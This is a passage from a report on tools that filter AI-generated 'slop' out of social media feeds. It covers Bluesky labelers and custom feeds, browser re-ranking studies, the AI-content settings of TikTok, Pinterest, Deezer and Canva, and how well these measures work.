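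The operator of the AI Imagery Labeler asks people to appeal by sending the labeler a report. The operator also warns that they don't regularly check posts that mention it. Since users send reports to labelers they subscribe to, an artist whose work was mislabeled may first have to subscribe to the service that mislabeled it. Bluesky doesn't require labelers to accept reports, so some may offer no formal way to appeal.

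Even Bluesky's paid moderators can be slow to fix mistakes. Singh and colleagues counted 206,724 reversed labels on posts. The median time from post to reversal was 3.4 days for sexual content and more than six weeks for spam, by which time restoring a post does its author little good.

Volunteers do answer complaints. The operators of Skywatch Blue, another independent labeler, admitted to one user that some experimental automation had become "a little over zealous" and said they had scaled it back to reduce false positives. They told another person that automation had labeled them by mistake and that the problem was now fixed. Other complaints went to the wrong service, including one about a label that Bluesky itself had applied. When 20 labelers can mark the same post, people need to know which one applied a label before they can dispute it.

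Some disputes are about whether an accurate label should exist at all. The software developer Simon Willison describes a labeler that marks people who attended private schools. Its creator deliberately included pupils on scholarships, and some of the people labeled were unhappy about it. Willison sees opportunities for abuse, but thinks this labeler isn't hugely different from a separate web page with the same information, because labelers are opt-in. That seems right for a label that only informs, but less convincing for one that subscribers use to hide posts, because hiding an artist's posts reduces their audience in a way that a separate web page doesn't.

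Voting might make labels more legitimate. McArthur (2025) presented PMsky, where users propose labels for posts and vote on each other's proposals. A labeler then publishes the labels that reach a consensus, which it can define as a simple majority or a stricter threshold. This could work well for "slop", which is a matter of taste. Voting on whether an image is AI-generated is riskier, because a crowd can be confidently wrong about how someone made a picture, and an artist's opponents could organize to vote to label their work as AI.

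### Counter-labelers

People who like AI have built their own filter. Joshua (2026), in *Bidirectional List-Based Labelers, but for Small Communities*, describes the Anti "Anti-AI" Labeler, which tracks users who subscribe to certain lists so that people comfortable with AI can avoid them. One Bluesky user quoted in the note wanted to go further and openly identify as an "AI tech bro", so as to no longer see anyone who avoids such people.

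Tracking list subscribers across the whole network is apparently difficult, so Joshua proposes a smaller version that would serve only people who had liked the labeler and check only the accounts that had recently interacted with them. Joshua estimates that serving 5,000 users would take about 250,000 requests a day to Bluesky's servers, and thinks a laptop could handle the work, but hadn't tried it. Bluesky generally allows 3,000 requests every five minutes from one internet address, or 864,000 a day, so the plan looks feasible.

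A counter-labeler that marks supporters of the AI Imagery Labeler doesn't correct that service's labels, so it doesn't help an artist who has been wrongly marked. It may even make the mistake harder to fix, because the artist and the people who could report it would no longer see each other's posts.

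## Custom feeds and third-party re-ranking

Unlike a labeler, a custom feed selects which posts to show, so it can replace synthetic media with other posts. On Bluesky, anyone can make a custom feed that other users can read.

### From a rule to a feed

Bluesky's own app has no tool for making feeds, so most creators use an outside service. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) interviewed 24 feed creators for *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, and 21 of them relied on services such as SkyFeed, Graze or Bluesky Feed Creator.

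1. The creator writes a rule. It is usually a set of words or hashtags, and it may also name accounts or labels to include or exclude.
2. The service's server reads Bluesky's public stream of posts and records the ones that match.
3. When a reader opens the feed, Bluesky's AppView requests posts from that server, which returns a list of post addresses in order.
4. The AppView fetches the posts, adds any labels and sends everything to the app.

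A reader's label settings also apply in custom feeds, so someone who hides posts labeled "AI Imagery" won't see them there, even if the feed's creator has never heard of the labeler.

Personalized feeds need much more complex systems than keyword feeds, which show every reader the same posts. AT Protocol's *MySky* describes a personalized feed of the same name with more than 60,000 daily users. The feed collects candidate posts from several sources, including accounts the reader follows and posts those accounts liked. It scores each candidate for likely engagement and for how constructive it is, and readers can change the weight of each score. A final stage keeps any one author or topic from dominating the feed, which could also help with the many versions of the same cat story.

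Neither score measures whether a post is synthetic. A developer could add a detector's output as a third score with a negative weight, and readers could then demote AI-generated posts as strongly as they liked.

### Removing posts or approving accounts

Custom feeds can keep out synthetic media by identifying and excluding it. Two of the creators Zhou and colleagues interviewed run art feeds with a no-AI policy, and one bans people who break it. A third, who runs a gaming feed, built a labeler for AI images with the aim "to always be neutral and factual: either it is or is not AI". Other creators connect their feeds to labelers that screen for AI images, spam or misinformation. Before the tools supported this, one creator had to add hundreds of accounts to a blocklist by hand.

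Like other filters, these feeds let through whatever they fail to identify. A feed based on hashtags is especially vulnerable because anyone can get a post into it by adding the right hashtag. Creators already deal with sellers who attach the ten most popular hashtags to every advertisement.

An allowlist doesn't need a detector, because the feed shows only approved accounts. Suppose a feed draws on 200 illustrators who post equally often, and one of them secretly switches to an image generator. The feed is then 0.5% synthetic, however much synthetic media there is on the rest of the network. By contrast, a filter that catches 90% of synthetic posts and wrongly removes 1% of real ones would leave a feed that was 9.2% synthetic if half the incoming posts were synthetic, and 48% synthetic if 90% were.

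Somebody still has to judge the accounts, but judging a person is easier than judging a picture. The creator can look at an illustrator's older work, ask for sketches or rely on other artists' recommendations. If this takes ten minutes per account, approving 500 illustrators takes about 83 hours. If each illustrator posts one picture a day, checking every picture for 30 seconds would take more than four hours a day and reach the same total in 20 days. The list still needs occasional rechecking, because an approved artist may start using a generator or sell the account.

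Approval also guarantees less when the account belongs to an organization. One of Bluesky's largest news feeds takes posts only from a vetted list of news organizations. That should keep out accounts that mass-produce fake stories, but newspapers also publish AI-written articles, which the feed would carry.

The drawback of an allowlist is that it excludes everything that isn't on it. If 10,000 illustrators post on a network and the list has 500 of them, the feed will never show its readers the other 95%. Newcomers lose the most, since the list's owner is unlikely to have heard of them. If allowlists became the normal way to avoid slop, an unknown young artist could find it very hard to get a first audience.

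One of the no-AI art feeds helps newcomers by showing only artists below a certain number of followers. But slop producers who open new accounts also start with no followers, so the feed probably needs more checking than most. A feed creator could run an open feed to find new artists and a stricter one for readers who want no AI at all.

Custom feeds can also change without warning. One creator turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another worried that someone could buy a popular feed and use it for their own agenda without anyone knowing. The buyer of a trusted no-AI art feed could fill it with AI pictures. Zhou and colleagues suggest telling readers more about how a feed selects posts, but note that publishing the exact keywords would help spammers get in. An allowlist largely avoids this problem, because knowing who is on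 the list doesn't get anyone else onto it.

### How many people use custom feeds

In January 2026, Zhou and colleagues collected data on 88,302 custom feeds by 41,955 creators. They used likes as a stand-in for subscribers because Bluesky's public data don't show who has pinned or opened a feed. The median was 3 likes and the mean was 26.9. Both figures appear to cover only the 49,069 feeds with at least one like, since dividing the total of 1,319,921 likes by that number gives 26.9. Including feeds with no likes lowers the mean to about 15 and the median probably to 1.

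| Likes | Number of feeds | Share of all 88,302 feeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39,233 | 44% |
| 1–10 | about 37,800 | 43% |
| 11–100 | about 9,900 | 11% |
| 101–1,000 | about 1,200 | 1.4% |
| Over 1,000 | 121 | 0.14% |

In principle, users can choose from a huge number of feeds, but only 121 had more than 1,000 likes. The most popular had 50,757, on a network that already had more than 40 million users.

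As with labelers, likes are a poor measure of use and may greatly understate how many people read a feed. One creator, who wrote a community feed from scratch, said it had to serve a million people at once during major events. Since no feed had more than 50,757 likes, that would be at least about 20 readers per like. But this is one creator's account of peak demand, and the ratio for an ordinary feed could be very different. Likes also don't measure how long people stay, or whether they read the feed instead of Bluesky's standard one or in addition to it. A person who spends five minutes a day in a no-AI art feed and an hour in the standard feed will still see plenty of synthetic media.

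Nobody knows how many of the 88,302 feeds try to keep out AI-generated content. The researchers used a language model to classify the feeds by their descriptions and recent posts, but many had no description or few posts, and the results weren't usable. The interviews suggest that most feeds rely on keywords, and a keyword rule with no other check lets in synthetic pictures as easily as painted ones.

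A personalized feed called For You became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky as the researchers were finishing their paper. *A complete guide to Bluesky* (Suder, 2024, last updated in August 2026) also recommends it to new users. Its success suggests that many people who leave the platform's algorithm want another one tailored to their tastes. A slop filter might therefore reach more people as a setting inside a feed like For You or MySky than as a separate feed.

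Outside feed creators are at a disadvantage because Bluesky can see which posts people click and view in its own Discover feed. Bluesky recently began sharing detailed interaction data with feed developers. One creator said this finally allowed "real recommendation work", while a tool developer disliked the idea of several parties tracking what people do.

People also have to find the feeds, and seven creators wanted more help from Bluesky with this. One said that new users have no idea custom feeds exist. Another complained that a new account still sees the same top feeds as two years ago, all in English and often about the United States. One creator had sent thousands of messages to promote a feed and said they couldn't keep doing it.

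### Unpaid work and server bills

Volunteers do nearly all of this work. Zhou and colleagues divide creators into two groups. Some provide a utility, which they describe as "set it and forget it", while others look after a community by welcoming members, moderating posts and settling disputes. A no-AI policy fits the second group better, because someone has to decide what to do when a member posts a picture that might be AI-generated. One creator likes being able to remove a person's posts from a feed, discuss the problem and then let the person back in.

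Simple feeds cost their creators little or nothing, because most tools have free versions. Bluesky Feed Creator charges for advanced features and inserts an advertisement for itself every 100 posts. Some creators ask readers for donations to cover these fees.

The developers of the tools have larger bills. One developer, whose service hosts thousands of feeds, has about 150 sponsors. Bluesky once gave the developer $1,000, which covered a couple of months, so the servers cost roughly $500 a month at the time. Traffic grew around the US elections, and donations no longer cover the costs.

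Advertising has worked for at least one creator. The owner of the large news feed with the vetted list earned an estimated $2,000 to $3,000 in a year through Graze's advertising marketplace and donated about half to projects for Bluesky's underlying protocol. The owner approves every advertisement. Advertisements make up about 2% of the feed, and each carries a hashtag that readers can mute.

This income is at most $250 a month for one of the largest feeds on Bluesky. It might pay for a simple feed's server, but AT Protocol puts the cost of running MySky's full system at thousands of dollars a month, even without an image detector. Most developers can avoid that cost by using MySky's API, though someone still has to pay for the shared system.

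Small feeds have even less chance of earning money. As one creator pointed out, anyone can copy a simple hashtag feed and offer it without advertisements. Several creators also felt uncomfortable profiting from other people's art. A carefully checked allowlist would be harder to build and perhaps easier to charge for, but a competitor could copy a published list in minutes.

### Feeds from plain-language requests

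Many creators struggle with regular expressions, the pattern-matching code behind most keyword rules. With a language model, a user can instead describe a feed in ordinary words and have the model select the posts.

People leave out things they care about when they describe the feed they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that interviews users about a feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities they want in a post. A language model then removes irrelevant posts from a collection and ranks the rest according to the answers.

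All 400 participants first described a feed without help. Half then went through the interview, and the other half wrote a second description with written advice on what to consider. Each participant compared their two feeds without knowing which was which. Of those who did the interview, 48% preferred the feed it produced, 29% preferred their first feed and 23% had no preference. Written advice made little difference, with 33% preferring the second feed and 28% the first. The interview also reduced the share of posts that people disliked from 28% to 22%.

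The interview helped partly by reminding people of what they wanted to avoid, such as self-promotion and posts that were only advertising links. A similar interview could ask about AI-generated posts, and whether the user objects to all of them or only to the bad ones. But some participants found the interview feeds repetitive, and in some cases the extra preferences left too few good posts. A request for funny, original, human-made cat videos with no reposts could have the same result.

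The study doesn't show whether such a feed could exclude synthetic media. It used a fixed set of 20,000 Bluesky posts, and participants were told that the system couldn't handle images or video. To follow a request for "no AI pictures", the system would also need labels, provenance metadata or an image detector.

Bluesky's own version of this idea is Attie, an app that runs on Anthropic's Claude. Jay Graber, who had stepped down as Bluesky's chief executive to work on new products, presented it at a conference in late March 2026. The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* gives "Show me electronic music and experimental sound from people in my network" as one sample request. Attie was separate from the Bluesky app and invitation-only. At first, users could view their feeds only inside Attie, but access from Bluesky was planned, according to heise online's *Bluesky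 introduces AI assistant "Attie" for custom social feeds*.

Bluesky hoped that Attie would help reduce AI slop and misinformation, but many of its users rejected it. By March 30, about 125,000 of them had blocked Attie's account and only 1,500 followed it, according to a Mashable article quoted in beSpacific's *Bluesky’s new AI is being rejected by users*. Only Vice President JD Vance's account had more blocks. Tangermann reports in *Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform’s New AI* that when one user told Graber "we don't want it", Graber answered that they didn't have to use it.

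The blocks are poor evidence about the quality of Attie's feeds. Applied Humanism's *What 143,000 Blocks Actually Mean* (2026) points out that almost none of the people who blocked the account could have tried the app. But the reaction shows that some of the people who most want to avoid AI-generated posts also object to AI products in general, so they may refuse a filter that depends on a language model. An allowlist they maintain by hand would suit them better.

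Attie has since expanded beyond feeds. Begeek's *Avec Attie, Bluesky veut aider les utilisateurs à comprendre le web social* (2026) reports that in July it gained Quests, a research mode for studying trends and communities on Bluesky's network. 24matins' *Attie* (2026) reports that in October Bluesky added tools for making websites, games, quizzes and polls. Heise online's *Bluesky bohrt KI-Tool „Attie“ auf* (2026) notes that the company preferred to advertise these tools on X rather than to its own users. In half baked's *thoughts on attie* (2026), even a developer who likes both AI and Bluesky's protocol called Attie poorly built and the wrong product for the company. There seems to be no published test of whether Attie's feeds contain less slop than Bluesky's standard feed.

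### Re-ranking experiments in the browser

Researchers have used browser extensions to re-rank posts on platforms without custom feeds. The three experiments described here show whether this method works with real feeds and whether people notice, but none of them tested removing synthetic media.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) studied 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension intercepted each user's feed and sent it to a server, where a language model scored political posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content. Posts with at least four kinds counted as hostile. After three days without changes, the extension demoted hostile posts for some participants and added more of them for others, while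 control groups kept their usual feeds.

Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The time people spent on X and how often they liked or reposted content did not change significantly. Re-ranking caused a delay of about three seconds when someone first opened the feed.

Demotion reduced exposure to hostile posts by 91%, which is the most useful result for a slop filter. The extension left those posts in the feed, but participants rarely scrolled far enough to see them. If demoting synthetic posts worked equally well, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of other posts would reduce the synthetic share of what people see from 50% to about 15%, compared with 9% if it hid the flagged posts completely. The share under demotion would probably be higher than 15%,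 because hostile posts made up only about 11% of these feeds. If half the feed were synthetic, readers would run out of other posts much sooner and reach the demoted ones.

As is usual with extensions, the researchers also couldn't search everything on X, so to show people more hostile posts, they had to take them from other participants' feeds. An extension that replaced slop with good human-made posts would have to find those posts in a similar way.

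Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, gave people more control over the ranking. Their extension collected posts from each participant's X feed, and a language model scored every post from 0 to 6 on 19 values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. Each value had a weight between −1 and 1, and the ranking score was the weighted sum

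score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where v is the post's score on a value and w is the weight. The researchers then showed the original and re-ranked feeds side by side on their own website and asked which was which. Guessing would have been right half the time.

In the first experiment, with 141 people, each re-ranked feed promoted one value that the participant held strongly, and participants identified it in 76.1% of trials. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognized their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved several. A synthetic-media slider could add a term to the formula that demotes AI-generated posts in general but lets through one that scores very well on other things. This might suit people who enjoy "Chloe VS History" but not Shrimp Jesus.

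People might find it hard to tell whether such a slider was working. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. A filter could help by showing how many posts it had demoted that day and letting the user inspect them, which would also expose its false positives.

The largest of the three experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), re-ranked Facebook, X and Reddit for 9,386 people from September 2024 to February 2025. It compared the platforms' usual rankings with five alternatives, which variously promoted constructive posts, demoted toxic ones, replaced political posts or added news. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. They also slightly reduced reports of positive experiences on the platforms.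 Participants spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X.

The extension could reorder, delete and add posts on all three sites, so a slop filter could use the same design. But only 55% of the 17,095 people who installed the extension kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. Everyone who installed it had agreed to join a study, so this figure is weak evidence of how long people would keep a filter they chose themselves.

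The researchers recorded 196 million items that participants saw in their feeds. Running detectors over that archive could show how much synthetic media reached long-time users of these platforms. Studies of search results and new accounts can't show this. The estimate would cover only desktop feeds in the winter of 2024–25, before much of the flood arrived.

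## The platforms' own AI settings

A platform that builds its own filter avoids most of the problems outside developers face. It has the original files and the uploaders' declarations, and its filter works inside the phone app. It can also replace an unwanted post with anything else on the platform. But few platforms offer such a filter, and most of those only reduce the amount of AI content users see, without removing it entirely.

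### How rare these settings are

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined what 40 popular social media platforms had published about AI-generated content by the spring of 2025. Twenty-seven had explicit rules on it. Most of these platforms applied their existing bans on things like impersonation and spam to AI content, and 18 had rules or systems for disclosing and labeling it. Only four described a way for users to adjust how much of it they see: the art sites DeviantArt and Pixiv, the writing platform Medium, and Pinterest, whose control was still planned.

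Labeling was therefore more than four times as common as user control. A platform that can label a post already has the information needed to hide it, so the gap is presumably due more to business reasons than to engineering limits.

Pixiv has the simplest control, which lets users show or hide AI-generated work in search results. Pixiv defines this as work made entirely or mostly by AI. Uploaders must label such work themselves, so the filter depends heavily on their honesty. Medium points readers to its ordinary "Show less" option, which they can use on any story.

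YouTube and Instagram were not among the four. Both required uploaders to disclose realistic AI-generated content and labeled it, but viewers who wanted less of it had to rely on general tools such as "Not interested". Either company may have added a dedicated setting since then, as TikTok did a few months after the researchers collected their data.

### What the newer controls change

| Control | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
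|---|---|---|
| Pinterest's category settings (October 2025) | How often AI-generated images appear in certain categories | Other categories, and images Pinterest doesn't recognize as AI-generated |
| TikTok's slider (November 2025) | The amount of AI content in the For You feed | Search results, and videos TikTok doesn't recognize as AI-generated |
| Deezer's toggle (October 2026) | Whether fully AI-generated music appears in search results | Songs that are only partly AI-generated |
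| Canva's switch (November 2026) | Access to most generative tools, and the amount of AI content in Canva's library | Some AI editing tools, and AI content that Canva misses |
| LinkedIn's "Seems like AI slop" button (2026) | Lets a reader report a post | Posts the reader hasn't seen yet |

**Pinterest.** The company began rolling out its setting on October 16, 2025, according to PPC Land. Under "refine your recommendations", users can ask for fewer AI-generated images in beauty, art, fashion and home decor, which Pinterest chose because they are especially prone to AI content. The setting works only on "eligible image Pins", and Pinterest doesn't promise a feed without AI (Welle, 2025, *Pinterest’s ‘tuner’ lets you dial down the amount of AI content*). It also affects only images that Pinterest's system can identify as AI-generated, according to Social Media Today.

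These limits multiply. Suppose half the AI-generated images in someone's feed fall into the four categories, and Pinterest recognizes 67% of them, the share of test files it labeled in Indicator's spring 2026 audit. Even if the setting removed every image it recognized in those categories, it would remove only about a third of the AI-generated images in the feed. A feed that was 50% synthetic would still be about 40% synthetic. Pinterest may do better, because it also runs its own detectors and may recognize some images without labeling them.

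Mistakes are a particular worry in the art category. 404 Media describes complaints from Pinterest users that the site labels hand-drawn art as AI-modified. If the setting relies on the same judgments, a wrong label could also mean that fewer people see an artist's work. Artists can at least appeal on Pinterest, which, along with the video site Vimeo, was one of only two platforms where Gao and colleagues found an appeals process for wrong AI labels.

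**TikTok** said in *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) that it would soon start testing an AI control in its "Manage topics" menu, which already had sliders for more than ten subjects, including dance and sports. Users can move the new slider in either direction, so a fan of AI-generated history videos can ask for more of them. TikTok says the control is meant to tailor the feed, not to remove AI content entirely.

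TikTok had labeled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by then, but users upload more than 100 million pieces of content a day, according to Fast Forward's *TikTok Lets You Filter Out Its Billion AI Videos*. The labeled videos equal about 13 days of uploads. Even if TikTok had added every label within a single year, the labeled videos would make up only about 3.6% of that year's uploads.

Six months later, Kapwing found that 59% of the videos shown to its new TikTok account were AI slop. Missing labels can explain only part of the difference. If TikTok labeled one AI video in three, as it did with Indicator's test files, AI videos would still make up only about 11% of uploads. Unless that share grew enormously in those six months, TikTok's recommender must have been showing the account far more AI videos than a random selection of uploads would contain. This is encouraging in one respect,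 since changing the ranking could remove much of that excess.

**Deezer**, the French music service, announced on October 13, 2026 that it would add an AI music toggle by the end of the year. In the company's announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Wendel (2026) writes that users will be able to remove fully AI-generated music "completely from their streaming experience". But the only effect Wendel describes is that AI-generated tracks, albums and their artists will disappear from search results. Deezer already keeps them out of all users' recommendations.

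That leaves the music already in people's playlists. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 brought at least one fully AI-generated track with them. In the eight-country survey itself, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no such music.

The two figures describe different groups of people, and a single AI track is enough to count someone in the 57%. If every newcomer had 500 tracks and AI music was spread among them at random, only 0.17% of the tracks would need to be AI for 57% of people to have at least one. Still, many of these people probably don't know which of their tracks are AI. A toggle that also marked or skipped AI tracks in existing playlists would help them more than one that only changes search.

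**Canva.** Canva is a design app, not a social network, but it has a large library of images and other material that users put into their own work. Washenko (2026) reported the new settings on November 19 in *Canva will let users switch off most generative AI*. The settings turn off tools such as the image generator and Magic Expand, which uses AI to extend a photo beyond its edges. According to gen-ai.news' *Canva Adds Toggle to Disable Generative AI Features* (2026), the background remover and Magic Grab, which moves objects within a picture, stay on because Canva regards them as editing aids.

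Canva's settings address two requests from designers, who may be tired of AI buttons in the menus or may want stock photos taken by photographers. The switch turns off most of the generative tools, which largely satisfies the first request. Excluding AI images from stock photo results depends on Canva's ability to recognize them in its library, and Collins (2026) warns in *You can now turn off AI content and features on Canva* that some may still appear.

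LinkedIn's button is the only one of the five settings that lets readers report slop; the other four filter by how content was made. The button is a better match for what most of the Reddit posters in Li and Banks' study complained about, but it is a weaker filter because readers have to come across each post before they can report it. Other readers benefit only if LinkedIn uses the reports to demote similar posts or the accounts behind them.

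### An audit of TikTok's older controls

TikTok's announcement gives no figure for how much the lowest slider setting reduces AI content. An outside test would need to compare accounts that differ only in their slider setting. Researchers have already used this method to test other controls.

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether TikTok users can get rid of a topic they previously enjoyed. They ran the Android app on simulated phones, with software that swiped through the feed and pressed the buttons. They cloned accounts because accounts used separately soon develop different viewing histories, which makes it hard to tell what a control has done.

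1. An original account watches every video on a topic, such as cooking, and skips everything else.
2. The researchers record the messages in which the app reports this viewing to TikTok.
3. They rewrite the messages so that they appear to come from a new account, and use the app's own code to add valid security signatures.
4. They send the messages to TikTok, which then treats the new account as if it had watched the same videos.

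To check the method, the researchers made four clones of an account that watched cooking videos, then requested the next 200 videos for each clone. All four feeds had far more cooking videos than the feeds of accounts with no history, and none differed significantly from the original account's feed.

In the first experiment, six clones of a cooking enthusiast each went through 200 videos. Two kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them within two seconds, and two watched them and then pressed "Not Interested".

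| Response to cooking videos | Cooking videos out of 400 | Share of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching | 122 | 30.5% |
| Skipped | 64 | 16% |
| Pressed "Not Interested" | 19 | 4.75% |

Skipping roughly halved the share of cooking videos, while "Not Interested" reduced it to about the level of an account with no history, with only about ten presses per account. The measured shares are probably a little low in all three groups, because the language model that classified the videos missed about a fifth of the cooking videos in a validation test.

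The researchers then ran a longer experiment 15 times, five each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not Interested" worked better than skipping in ten runs, and the other five showed no significant difference. After 200 videos, some accounts went back to watching the topic, while matching accounts continued to reject it. The researchers counted the topic as having returned if an account that went back to it saw significantly more videos on it than its match did. The topic returned in 5 of the 15 runs for accounts that had pressed "Not Interested", and in 11 of 15 for those that had only skipped.

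Kaplan and colleagues call this a "relapse", and it would matter to someone trying to give up gambling. But it doesn't show that the button's effect wears off, because these accounts had started watching the topic again. None of them stopped pressing the button and just skipped the videos. Most users arguably want a recommender to respond when they watch cooking videos.

Watching an AI-generated video, though, is a poor sign of interest in it. People may watch a suspicious clip to the end, or play it twice, to work out whether it is real, and TikTok could easily count this as interest.

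The experiment also shows what a very consistent user can achieve, since the software acted on every cooking video it recognized. Kaplan and colleagues warn that real users may get different results, and note that many people may not know about the button, which is hidden in the "Share" menu or behind a long press.

An older study of real users was less encouraging. In 2022 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published *Does This Button Work?*, using data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed an extension that tracked their YouTube recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations compared with a control group. "Don't recommend channel" was the most effective option, at 43%.

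The two studies aren't directly comparable. Mozilla counted recommendations that resembled a video the user had rejected, whereas Kaplan and colleagues counted everything on a topic. Mozilla's volunteers also continued to use YouTube as they liked. But the advantage of blocking whole channels matters for slop because much of it comes from accounts that post little else.

### Why AI content is harder to reject than a topic

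TikTok's menu lists AI-generated content alongside subjects like dance and sports, even though AI can be used to make videos about any subject.

A recommender may misinterpret clicks on buttons like "Not Interested" when a user is objecting to AI-generated content. It can identify cooking videos fairly easily, because the same people tend to watch them and the captions mention food. But suppose a user rejects an AI-generated cat story, an AI-generated tour of ancient Rome and a picture of Shrimp Jesus. From the first two, the recommender is likely to infer that the user dislikes cats and history. The user may then see fewer videos from human cat owners and historians, while AI-generated videos on other subjects keep coming. This could be why some of the Reddit posters had clicked "not interested" hundreds of times with so little effect.

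A recommender might still learn to recognize some slop indirectly. If people who watch one kind of AI-generated video also watch other kinds, their viewing habits will link those videos. But this would identify the videos by their audience rather than by how they were made, so it would miss an AI-generated documentary that appeals to ordinary history fans and would probably catch a lot of human-made brainrot.

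Uploaders' incentives differ too. Someone who posts a recipe wants people who like cooking to find it, so they will usually say what it is in the caption, but someone who posts a fake kitten rescue may lose viewers by admitting that it is fake.

A slider for AI content avoids the confusion between subjects and methods because the user states the preference directly. But TikTok then has to identify which videos are AI-generated, as eWeek's *TikTok Gives Users More Control Over AI Videos* points out. The audit allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. Reducing cooking videos from 30.5% to 4.75% of a feed is equivalent to filtering out about 89% of them before the feed is filled. If the slider's lowest setting worked equally well on every AI video that TikTok recognized, it would remove about 89% of those videos and none of the AI videos that TikTok missed.

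| Share of AI videos that TikTok recognizes | Synthetic share of a feed that starts at 59% |
|---|---|
| One third | 50% |
| Two thirds | 37% |
| All | 14% |

These figures may overstate how well the slider works, since TikTok doesn't intend it to remove all AI content. But TikTok may recognize more AI videos than it visibly labels, and its detection models could also identify some that arrive without metadata.

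### Exclusions that apply to everyone

Some companies restrict AI-generated videos themselves instead of leaving the choice to users. Since July 2026, Snapchat has barred wholly AI-generated videos from being recommended in Spotlight, its feed of short public videos. Videos edited with Snapchat's own AI tools remain eligible and will carry an indicator, according to Snap's announcement, *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight* (2026). Tubefilter (2026) reports that creators can no longer submit wholly AI-generated videos to Spotlight or earn money from them there.

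Snap concedes that "no detection system is perfect" but gives no accuracy figures. It also doesn't say how much of a video a person must make before it no longer counts as wholly AI-generated. A producer might argue that adding a human voice to a generated cat story is enough.

Medium has a similar policy for text. Writers may post fully AI-generated articles, but Medium doesn't recommend them or let writers put them behind its paywall. Gao and colleagues also found two platforms that ban AI-generated posts, Stack Overflow and the review site Yelp. Their users come for other people's knowledge or experience, so an AI-generated answer or restaurant review has little value there.

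According to Fortune (2026), Spotify will leave "AI Personas" (artist profiles that don't represent an actual human) out of its suggested playlists unless a listener chooses to include them. Listeners who dislike such music don't have to do anything. Spotify also judges the profile instead of each song, so a human musician who uses AI for a backing track shouldn't be affected.

The main advantage of a default is its reach. If half of every feed is synthetic, a filter that catches only a third of synthetic posts but works for everyone lowers the average synthetic share to 40%. An optional filter that catches 90% would match that only if about a quarter of users switched it on.

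Errors also do more harm when a filter is on by default. If a filter used by one in ten people wrongly hides an illustrator's work, the illustrator loses at most about a tenth of their audience, but if the platform hides the work for everyone, the illustrator disappears from recommendations completely. A platform that excludes AI content by default should therefore require more certainty before hiding something than it would for an optional filter, and should give people a way to appeal. It could also offer a more aggressive setting to users willing to accept more mistakes.

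People who like AI-generated videos also lose out under a default like Snapchat's. A fan of "Chloe VS History" could turn up TikTok's slider, but Spotlight has no equivalent for someone who wants wholly AI-generated videos recommended. Spotify's approach seems better in this respect, although fewer people will discover AI music they might have enjoyed.

### What Deezer's exclusion has achieved

Deezer has the longest public record of excluding AI content by default. According to its *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025), by September 2025 the company was receiving about 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 28% of new music, and was already keeping them out of its recommendations. By October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, and on peak days they made up more than half of all new tracks. Between January 2025 and August 2026 the company removed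 over 42 million tracks from its algorithmic recommendations and its editors' playlists.

Yet fully AI-generated tracks account for only 1% to 3% of what people play. Deezer says in *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) that the share is so low "thanks to" its own measures. That may be partly true, but the figures don't prove it.

Comparing uploads with streams is misleading. Listeners spend much of their time on famous artists and songs that are years old, so almost any large collection of new tracks by unknown artists would get a small share of streams. A fairer comparison would be with human-made tracks that equally obscure artists uploaded on the same days. The exclusion would look powerful if those tracks got ten times as many plays from real listeners, and almost irrelevant if they got about the same number.

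Most streams of AI music don't come from real listeners. Deezer says up to 85% of them were fraudulent in 2025, meaning that someone artificially inflated play counts, usually to collect royalties. If the same proportion holds now, genuine listening to AI music makes up only about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Fraudsters choose which tracks to play, so removing those tracks from recommendations would do little to stop them. Deezer's refusal to pay royalties on fraudulent streams is a more direct deterrent.

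The 1% to 3% also covers only the tracks Deezer's detector identifies. Deezer says the detector can recognize music from the most widely used generators, such as Suno and Udio, and is getting better at identifying music from tools it hasn't trained on. But any AI track the detector misses can still appear in recommendations, and Deezer will count its streams as human-made music, which makes the AI share look smaller.

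The playlists that new Deezer subscribers bring from other services offer a rough comparison with those services. They show that AI music reaches many listeners elsewhere, which fits Deezer's explanation. However, Deezer hasn't said what share of its long-standing users have an AI track in their playlists, so we can't tell whether its users encounter less AI music than other people do.

Deezer could settle the question by switching off the exclusion for a small, random group of listeners for a month and comparing how much AI music they and everyone else played, not counting fraudulent streams. It could also record whether each play began with a recommendation, a search or a playlist. If the two groups played similar amounts of AI music per listener, the low share would mostly reflect a lack of interest, and neither the exclusion nor the new toggle would make much difference to what people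 hear.

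## What users, platforms and filter makers stand to gain

Surveys suggest that many people want less AI-generated content in their feeds, but few seem to have done much about it. Platforms have mixed motives for helping them, and outside filter makers must find a way to pay for checking every post.

### What people say and what they do

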